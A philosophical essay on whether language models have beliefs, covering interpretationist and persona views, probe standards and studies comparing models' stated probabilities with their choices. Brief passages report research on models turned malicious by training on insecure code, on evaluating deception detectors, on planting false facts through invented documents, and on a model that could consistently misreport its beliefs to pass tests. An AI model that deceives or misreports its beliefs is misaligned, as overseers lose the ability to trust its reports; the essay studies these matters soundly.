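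Goldstein and Levinstein describe their argument as starting from ordinary abilities rather than a theory of belief. ChatGPT can answer questions and make suggestions. Anyone who answers a question normally understands it and takes something to be the answer, so they argue that we should attribute such beliefs to ChatGPT along with the ability. Cappelen and Dever think observers make sense of chatbots by attributing a rich set of attitudes and capacities to them together. They also warn against treating every feature of human thought as a requirement for any thought.

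Davidson used holism to deny that dogs have beliefs, but the same holism supports attributing beliefs to language models, since a chatbot can say a great deal about oaks, cats and the oldest tree in the garden. If a network of connected sentences were enough for belief, models would be much better candidates than dogs.

But "answering a question" may be ambiguous. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, says that people converse for reasons. They ask questions because they want to know something and think the other person may be able to tell them. If answering requires reasons of this kind, someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will also doubt that it answers questions. If it requires only producing suitable words, then Block's machine, which looks up its replies, also answers questions.

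The thesis also works poorly for systems with uneven abilities. People's capacities to remember, infer and revise normally come together, so we can reasonably infer one from another. A model may explain a tax rule correctly and then misapply it in the next sentence. Its success with the explanation is therefore weaker evidence of the other capacities than a person's would be. Attributing all these capacities together obscures whether the model has each one, which is what most needs checking.

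### Quasi-belief and belief*

Chalmers takes a much less demanding position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describing the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. The museum's agent quasi-believes that the fault is in the discount rule because it says so, edits the rule and expects the test to pass. Calling this a quasi-belief doesn't imply that it falls short of a real one. The term lets people who disagree about machine consciousness discuss what the agent will do next.

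Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that on Chalmers's account ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, would also have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree. Chalmers could answer that quasi-desires help very little in predicting ELIZA's behavior, since a list of its key words predicts it better. Congdon also thinks philosophers must eventually say whether a quasi-belief is a belief. This is a fair point, because the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question.

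In an exchange with the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, Schwitzgebel applies his dispositional account to the same issue. As a superficialist, he sets aside a system's hidden structure. If we focus on behaviour, robots and language models may soon have beliefs, or may already have them. If belief also requires consciousness, we may be unable to tell whether an advanced machine believes anything, because we won't know whether it is conscious. He therefore uses "belief*" for a state like belief but without the conscious part.

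The concept of belief*, which doesn't require experience, separates two ways a machine could fall short of belief. A machine without experience could never feel Joe's surprise at finding no beer in his fridge, but if it did everything else well, it could still fully believe* that there was beer in the fridge. Another machine might say that there was beer but order more every time someone asked for one. It would be an in-between case even of belief*, and finding out whether it was conscious wouldn't settle whether it believed there was beer.

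### Profiles in place of a verdict

Some philosophers prefer to describe systems with partial cognitive capacities rather than classify them. Anna Strasser argues that the usual division into mere tools and full social agents leaves out many artificial systems, and that we need categories in between. Leonard Dung breaks agency into dimensions, including how much a system pursues goals, how independent it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons.

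The museum's agent would get an uneven profile. It pursues its goal persistently, but somebody else chose the goal. It can directly change the website but nothing else in the building. It plans several steps ahead, but whether it acts for reasons is as controversial as whether it has beliefs. A chatbot built on the same model might score similarly on acting for reasons but much lower on planning and on its effect on the world.

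These dimensions measure agency, so they don't measure how belief-like the agent's states are. A similar profile for belief could record whether, and how often successfully, the agent uses what it found about visitors' ages when it writes its report, when it edits another file, and when a colleague asks about refunds. The museum's manager would learn more from this profile than from a yes or no. She may still want a short answer about whether to trust the report, and the profile can support one that applies to code but not to refunds.

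### The case for denial

A language model learns from text written by people who have beliefs, so we would expect it to sound like a believer whether or not it is one. Similarly, an actor playing a surgeon can talk convincingly about an operation without believing there is a patient. Chimpanzees are not trained on descriptions of how believers behave, so a chimpanzee's search behind the right rock is better evidence of belief than a chatbot's sentence about the rock.

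Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. They think any implicit beliefs models might have are about which pieces of text tend to occur together, because developers train models from start to finish to predict pieces of text.

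In their example, Sita is asked about travelling from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She works out which places the question is about, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and wants to give a sincere answer. Many models, by contrast, produce one piece of text, add it to what came before, and repeat.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model with some grasp of physics, for example, would be better at predicting the next word in a physics textbook. Training a model to predict text therefore doesn't settle what its internal states are about, just as evolution's selection for reproduction doesn't mean that all our beliefs are about reproduction.

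The contrast with Sita is also less sharp than it seems, because a system that produces words one at a time can evidently still do some planning. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which the chatbot Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line and influenced the words leading up to that word. The experiment doesn't show that Claude believed anything about rabbits.

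The objection that language models only imitate believers is strongest when the evidence for belief is conversation, and weaker for other evidence. For example, the museum's agent found a fault in code that nobody had written about, and the test then passed. An actor playing a programmer could do that only if he also knew how to program.

Critics also say that a model has nothing at stake. Sita would be embarrassed if she sent someone to the wrong station and would want to put it right, whereas nothing bad happens to the model if its directions are wrong. The obvious reply is that people believe many things in which they have no stake, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena.

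A critic can make the point more precisely with Stalnaker's account, which defines belief and desire together. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, so a system with no desires would have no beliefs. The dispute is then over whether a goal that comes from a user's message counts as a desire. For an interpretationist it probably does, as long as the agent pursues it in varied ways and gives up methods that fail. Someone who thinks desire requires feeling will disagree, but may still accept that the agent has beliefs*.

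The remaining objection is that a language model has no stable subject to hold beliefs. The same model may sound like a cautious librarian in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another. Assessing this objection requires deciding what the believer would be.

### The model, the conversation or the character

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model itself, the obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs, because a model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one part of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

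Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computers are. Chalmers favours a similar candidate, the thread, which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through. Jonathan Birch rejects both because he thinks that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting subject. He calls the character we seem to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

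Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model keeps more than a transcript. As it processes each word, it stores intermediate results and uses them to produce later words. When Llama 3 70B processes the next word or part of a word after the first 100, it has 64,000 links to these stored results (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier positions). The planned "rabbit" was among the things that Claude carried forward this way. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have to reread the transcript and form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that changing the model changes the mind, which favours the virtual instance over the thread.

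What the links carry matters more than how many there are, and the rabbit example is the better evidence. Birch could also point out that the same model can rebuild almost all of its stored results by rereading the transcript, as Beckmann and Butlin accept, so the transcript and the weights together nearly determine everything that was stored. But it doesn't follow that the stored states are unreal or do nothing while they exist.

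#### Characters that return

Another candidate is the persona, a stable character with its own apparent beliefs and values. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns a range of personas from human writing, and later training selects and refines one, the helpful "Assistant". Other personas remain available. When researchers trained models on insecure code, some became malicious on unrelated subjects too. Long conversations can also lead a model to adopt a character, which Chalmers calls Aura, that claims to be conscious.

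Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on how such a character persists. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had become Aura-like and changed only the model's stored results for its own earlier turns, not the text. When they asked the model who it was, all ten answers described it as a "ghost in the machine" before the change and as a "language model" afterwards. They regard the result as preliminary, but it suggests that the model continues a character partly by using stored traces of it.

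This leads them to two further views. On the instance-persona view, a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. But Aura begins with access to everything the Assistant had stored. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and we normally say that he remained one person. On the model-persona view, Aura is a single mind that appears in every conversation where the model adopts that character. A user who lost her account and coaxed Aura back in a new conversation would have found the same Aura, although it would remember nothing about her.

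If two users told Aura contradictory things about the same event, the model-persona view would imply that one mind believed both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that the two conversations happen at the same time. They don't choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views. The persona views depend on whether characters form distinct clusters inside a model or blend gradually into one another, and the evidence for distinct clusters is still limited.

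Different beliefs may belong to different candidates. Only the instance working for the museum has the information that the fault was in the age calculation. Information about Burundi is in the weights and can affect every conversation, so the model or one of its personas is a better candidate for holding beliefs based on it. Beckmann and Butlin are open to one system containing several kinds of mind.

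Whether a belief looks partial also depends on whether the believer is the model or something specific to each conversation. Suppose people ask a model the same historical question in 100 separate conversations, and it gives one date in 60 and another in the rest. If the believer is the model, its dispositions are divided, and it is in between believing and not believing each date. If each conversation has its own believer, there may be 60 that fully believe one date and 40 that fully believe the other. To find out, a tester would have to continue each conversation and see whether the later answers fit the date the model gave first. Asking for the date again wouldn't be enough, because the model could copy it from the transcript. She could instead ask how old someone was that year, or which of two events came first.

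## Tests of how belief-like a language model's behaviour is

Testers can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, for example by asking how old someone was in the year given in its previous answer. Researchers now run such checks on hundreds of cases at a time. Some researchers compare a model's statements with its choices, and others look inside the model for a state that functions as a belief.

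### Four standards for an internal state

Economists often offer people bets to find out what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method fits language models badly, because a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, and restart it with no memory of the last attempt. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that helps determine what the model writes.

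The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that receives some of the model's internal activity while the model processes a sentence. The probe uses only this activity, not the sentence itself, to estimate whether the model treats the sentence as true. The probe's findings should meet four standards.

- Accuracy: the tag should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to know the answer, such as which country Paris is in.
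- Coherence: "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should have opposite tags, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tag should work for cities, numbers and plants.
- Use: the tag should affect the model's output in the way a belief would.

A state can partly meet any of these standards. It might be accurate about most cities but few plants, stay the same under most rewordings, or affect what the model says but not what it recommends. Herrmann and Levinstein think the better a state does on all four, the more helpful it is to call that state belief-like. They don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't have it either.

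No single standard is enough to show that a model has something like beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, and the probes did well on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained the word "not". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

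Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't be confident of both. But if a model tagged sentences by whether most Westerners believe them, those tags would pass many of the same tests, so coherence doesn't show that a model's tags track truth.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the tag by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model advises a thrifty customer to buy a $50 record player over a similar one at $75. If researchers flip the tag on "75 is bigger than 50" and the model now recommends the more expensive one "because it is cheaper", that is good evidence that the tag guided its advice. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark have run simpler tests of this kind by altering a model's internal activity and checking whether it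 still judged sentences correctly. There is no general test yet, because nobody understands well enough how everything a model represents affects what it writes.

Uniformity is the hardest standard to justify. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern marking truth could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, and admit that they want uniformity partly because researchers would struggle to find many different patterns. Uniformity is worth hoping for on those grounds, but they are a poor reason to deny that a model without it has beliefs. If Moore and Botterill are right that people store beliefs in several formats, people might not meet this standard either.

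### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder studied only behaviour. Suppose a doctor asks a model how likely it is that a 70-year-old patient has chronic kidney disease. In a second conversation she asks whether to screen him, and in a third she offers the model a bet on whether he has the disease. If the model acts as though it has a degree of belief about this patient, a single number should be enough to predict all three answers.

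The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease. Other cases came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the model had to judge whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it had to judge which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average response.

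For each case, the researchers collected 16 answers. Three were a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 formed four groups of three. The three decisions in a group are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. In one group, for example, the first instruction was to screen if the chance of disease is at least 10%. The second was to decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person. The third was to accept or decline a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one if he isn't.

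#### The formula and an example

The hidden number works through odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For each kind of decision, Smolin and Wilder estimated a threshold, which is the hidden number at which the model says yes half the time, and a steepness, which is how sharply its answers change around that point. They write the formula with logarithms, but it amounts to this:

odds of "yes" = (odds of the hidden number ÷ odds of the threshold)<sup>steepness</sup>

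Suppose the threshold is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. If the hidden number for a patient is 20%, its odds are 0.25, which is 2.25 times the threshold's odds. With a steepness of 1, the odds of "yes" are 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance. With a steepness of 3, they are about 11.4 to 1, a 92% chance.

| Hidden number | Chance of "yes", steepness 1 | Chance of "yes", steepness 3 |
|---|---|---|
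| 5% | 32% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% | 92% |

In the formula, a higher hidden number can only make "yes" more likely. Without some such limit, any model would pass the test, because one number with enough decimal places can encode any behaviour.

#### How well one number did

Smolin and Wilder fitted the thresholds and other settings on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated the hidden number from the model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the answers about probability from the decisions.

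The researchers scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of patient pairs ranked correctly. Each pair has one patient whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't, and the ranking is correct if the prediction gave the first patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower, though those models' decisions still tended to follow the hidden number loosely.

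For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate for a way of framing the decision, or a whole domain, that was not used in the fitting. For those models, one stated probability was also enough to recover over 90% of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers.

They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which made almost no difference. This result bears on in-between cases such as Edith, who says that the kettle is broken but fills it anyway. We could predict her behaviour better with one number for what she says and another for what she does. None of the nine models seems to have shown this split on these tasks. The weaker ones were more like Walter, whose answers and actions are both unreliable.

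A model should apply the same probability threshold to equivalent decisions, but weaker models often didn't. Many of them needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk described differently. This could be caution about gambling, which isn't necessarily irrational. The differences were smaller in more capable models and largely absent in the strongest. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it can be useful to treat weaker models as having degrees of belief too, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities.

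Their figures may be too favourable to some of the weaker models, because they exclude any case in which a program couldn't read all 16 answers. That left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with over 99% for both versions of GPT-5.6.

#### Where the number comes from

The models wrote out some reasoning before each answer. To see how much this reasoning affected the answers, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. After each piece, they asked the model for a probability five times. About half the variation in a model's answers on a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

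Two copies of a model can read the same patient's notes, reason differently, and settle on different estimates. Yet the answers a model gave after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict the answers it gave after another. This suggests that what looks like belief depends partly on the model and partly on the particular conversation.

#### What else would pass

High concordance is not enough for belief. A hospital's risk calculator, for example, might apply a fixed formula to a patient's age and blood pressure, report a probability, and recommend screening if that probability is above 10%. It would do almost perfectly on the medical part of this test, but nobody thinks it believes anything about the patient.

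The calculator's own formula predicts everything it does, so talk of belief adds nothing, as with the parcel sorter. No short formula covers kidney patients, suspected werewolves and survey experiments, with the evidence for each given in ordinary prose. I think this range of cases is better evidence that the models' behaviour is belief-like than their scores are. The range is still limited to single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder say longer tasks need testing too.

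### When words and choices disagree

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found models acting against their own stated confidence. They tested seven models, the strongest being GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin. If the market price implies a 25% chance of heads, for example, a bettor should bet on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

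Pal and colleagues then asked the models how likely various real events were, showed them the market's odds, and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. A sensible forecaster might treat the market's odds as evidence and move its estimate towards them, but that should make its bets smaller rather than reverse them.

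When Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value their winnings, the bets mostly stayed on the same side, with a correlation of about 90%, so the models weren't betting at random. Their actions were consistent with each other, and so were their statements. In this respect they look much more like Edith than like Walter.

Two further experiments gave milder results. In one, a model could answer a trivia question or use a search tool that always gave the right answer. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models generally searched more often, and changed their answers more often, when they were less confident, but the connection was only moderate. Models whose confidence matched their accuracy well were hardly more consistent than the rest.

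Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a subtler test. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If its stated probability reflects all the information it took from their records, those 40 should be ill no more often than the other 60. If they are ill more often, the diagnoses reflect information that the stated probability left out.

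Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, GPT-5 with very little, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the model's choices contained some information about who was ill that its stated probabilities did not. Adding the choices to predictions based on the stated probabilities reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5% or 6% for the others. Choices also tended to shift in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This pattern was clear in nine combinations, and only Llama on the task about infants with fever definitely failed to show it.

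### Breaking the rules of probability

A person's confidence in related claims should be consistent. If a model estimates that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and that the chance of heart disease is 30% for the smokers among them and 10% for the non-smokers, it should put this patient's chance at 18% (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%). When Yamin and colleagues ran checks of this kind, the models' answers were usually much less consistent with each other than those of a simple statistical program trained on the patients' data. Models that did well when the researchers compared their words with their choices didn't necessarily do well on these checks.

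Chacha Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Bayes' theorem specifies how much evidence should change one's confidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models don't apply it accurately unless they reason first. But *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier research in which larger models broke other rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

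### Why both sets of results can be right

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers testing different models. Pal and colleagues used older ones, while Yamin and colleagues used newer ones and found only small gaps in the strongest. Wilder also worked on that study, so its agreement with his later results is not fully independent. Progress is also uneven. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that newer and larger models are generally no better at telling which tasks they will succeed at, although Claude models have improved. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task.

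The researchers also counted different things as failures. Suppose a model should accept a bet whenever the chance of winning is above 20%, but accepts it only when the chance is above 30%. Pal and colleagues would count every bet it wrongly refuses as a mismatch. Smolin and Wilder estimate the threshold from the model's choices, so they would find 30% and predict those choices almost perfectly. A person who is too cautious about betting has beliefs as much as anyone else does, and her choices are easy to predict once we know her habit.

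The same is true of stated probabilities. If a model halves every probability below 50%, its numbers will break the rules of probability, but a patient with a higher risk will still get a higher number. Concordance will not change, because it depends only on the order. We could describe such a model as having degrees of belief but converting them into numbers badly.

Some of the reported mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its diagnoses probably also arises because Yamin and colleagues asked for them in separate conversations, to stop one answer from influencing the other. About half the variation in a model's estimates can depend on its reasoning in one conversation, so the model may reach a different estimate when it makes the diagnosis. Similarly, a radiologist might look at a scan on Monday and say that there is a 30% chance of a tumour. On Thursday, having forgotten this,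 she looks again, thinks the chance is more like 50%, and orders a biopsy. Her choice fits what she thought that day, but not what she said on Monday. It also contains extra information about the patient, because it comes from a second look.

If so, a model should be more consistent within a conversation than between conversations. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, stronger models mostly follow the basic rules of probability within a single dialogue but often break them across different ones. But this could also be because the model can read its earlier answers within a dialogue and make later ones match.

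None of this explains away the Edith-like betting. Random differences between conversations would make a model's bets vary, and these were steady.

### Failures that come from the test

Some mismatches depend on how the question is asked, as the astronomers' wrong answers about the Earth did. When Pal and colleagues told models to end their answers by stating their confidence, the models became more consistent about when to give way to a user. Their consistency score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by nearly 0.2 when the researchers measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, but rose by almost nothing when they measured it from the probabilities the model assigned to single words. If one extra instruction helps that much, the original failure was partly one of performance.

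Testers also don't know which measure of confidence to trust. The measures that Pal and colleagues used don't fully agree, and the researchers find two explanations equally plausible. Either none of the measures captures whatever guides the model's choices, or the model has no fixed confidence to capture. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's reported confidence of 95% may reflect how firmly it will stick to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be true. If so, testers who treat the figure as an estimate of truth are misreading it.

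Other failures are harder to excuse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes games in which a probe could read an accurate estimate of a hidden fact from the part of the model that was forming its move, but the move didn't make full use of that estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports something similar when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. The models' stated confidence was good enough for someone else to decide when they should decline to answer, but the models mostly kept answering. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that in a chess-like game with hidden information, a model's stated belief and its move can disagree at the moment it moves.

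Using information is a large part of believing it, so calling these performance failures just because the model had the information assumes the belief that is in dispute. In the strategy games, the model's state is accurate but the model uses it poorly, much as Schwitzgebel's Ben makes poor use of what he knows about the closed bridge. A better case for a performance failure would identify an obstacle, such as a confusing format, and show that the model uses the information once the obstacle is removed.

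Tests can also produce the beliefs they are meant to detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss experiments in which researchers put a model in a situation that encourages lying and then compare its answers with those it gave elsewhere. If the answers differ, the model may be lying or playing a character, or the new situation may have changed what it takes to be true. Suppose a model usually gives a library's closing time as five, but gives it as six after a tester tells it to act as a receptionist who has just read a new timetable. The tester can't call "six" a lie without finding out what the model takes the closing time to be in that conversation.

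### Facts that training puts in

Researchers can choose what a language model learns and inspect it as it learns, which they can't do with children. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in models and measured how deeply each one had taken hold. They checked whether the model used the fact in questions several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether probes found the fact represented in the same way as ordinary knowledge.

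Stating the fact in the prompt, or directly editing the model's weights, didn't work well by these measures. Training the model on many invented documents consistent with the fact often worked, and the model then treated the fact much like something it had learned in the usual way. But when a fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the model often abandoned it under questioning, and its internal representation of the fact often looked different.

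This gives some support to the idea that a belief depends on related beliefs, since a planted fact lasted better when it fitted with what else the model had learned. It doesn't support Davidson's stronger claim that the fact would have no content without them. It also shows why a correct answer is weak evidence by itself, as it was with the child who had memorised when the Pilgrims landed but didn't know who they were. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes testing a model on related facts as well as the original one, and giving it more credit for a structured belief if it gets them all right.

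Zucchet and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed models as they learned details about invented people. The models first learned general patterns, such as which answers were common. Their performance then stayed almost level for a while before they learned facts about individuals. During this plateau, they formed the internal connections they later used to recall those facts.

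A model in the early phase knows something about birthplaces in general but can't say where a particular person was born, much as a one-knower knows that "three" means more than one but can't tell it from "four". A tester who counted only correct answers would miss nearly all of the model's progress during the level period, just as failing a false-belief task didn't show which children were nearly ready to pass it.

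The comparison with children has limits. The models began to give confident false answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learned true answers about familiar people. Teaching them new facts later also quickly damaged their memory of old ones, whereas a child who learns her new teacher's name doesn't usually forget her old teacher's.

### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone who thinks language models have no beliefs can accept all of these measurements. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that agree too readily with their users, uses "beliefs" for the probabilities a model reports, without assuming that any inner state corresponds to them. A sceptic can use the word in the same way, much as Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs.

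Yamin and colleagues use two tests to compare what a model says with what it chooses. They proved that if a model passes both, its behaviour on the cases tested is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent who holds the beliefs the model reports. They describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it. A model clever enough to misreport its beliefs consistently could also pass.

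How the sceptic should respond depends on why she doubts that models have beliefs. If she thinks belief requires consciousness, these tests are irrelevant to her reason. If she is a representationalist, she can wait until someone finds an internal state that does well by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, and success at predicting behaviour gives her a reason to keep looking. But if she denies that models have beliefs because she thinks the probabilities they state are unrelated to their decisions, the evidence is now against her, at least for the strongest models on short tasks. For example, a doctor who asks one of those models for a patient's risk can usually predict from its answer whether it will recommend screening the patient.
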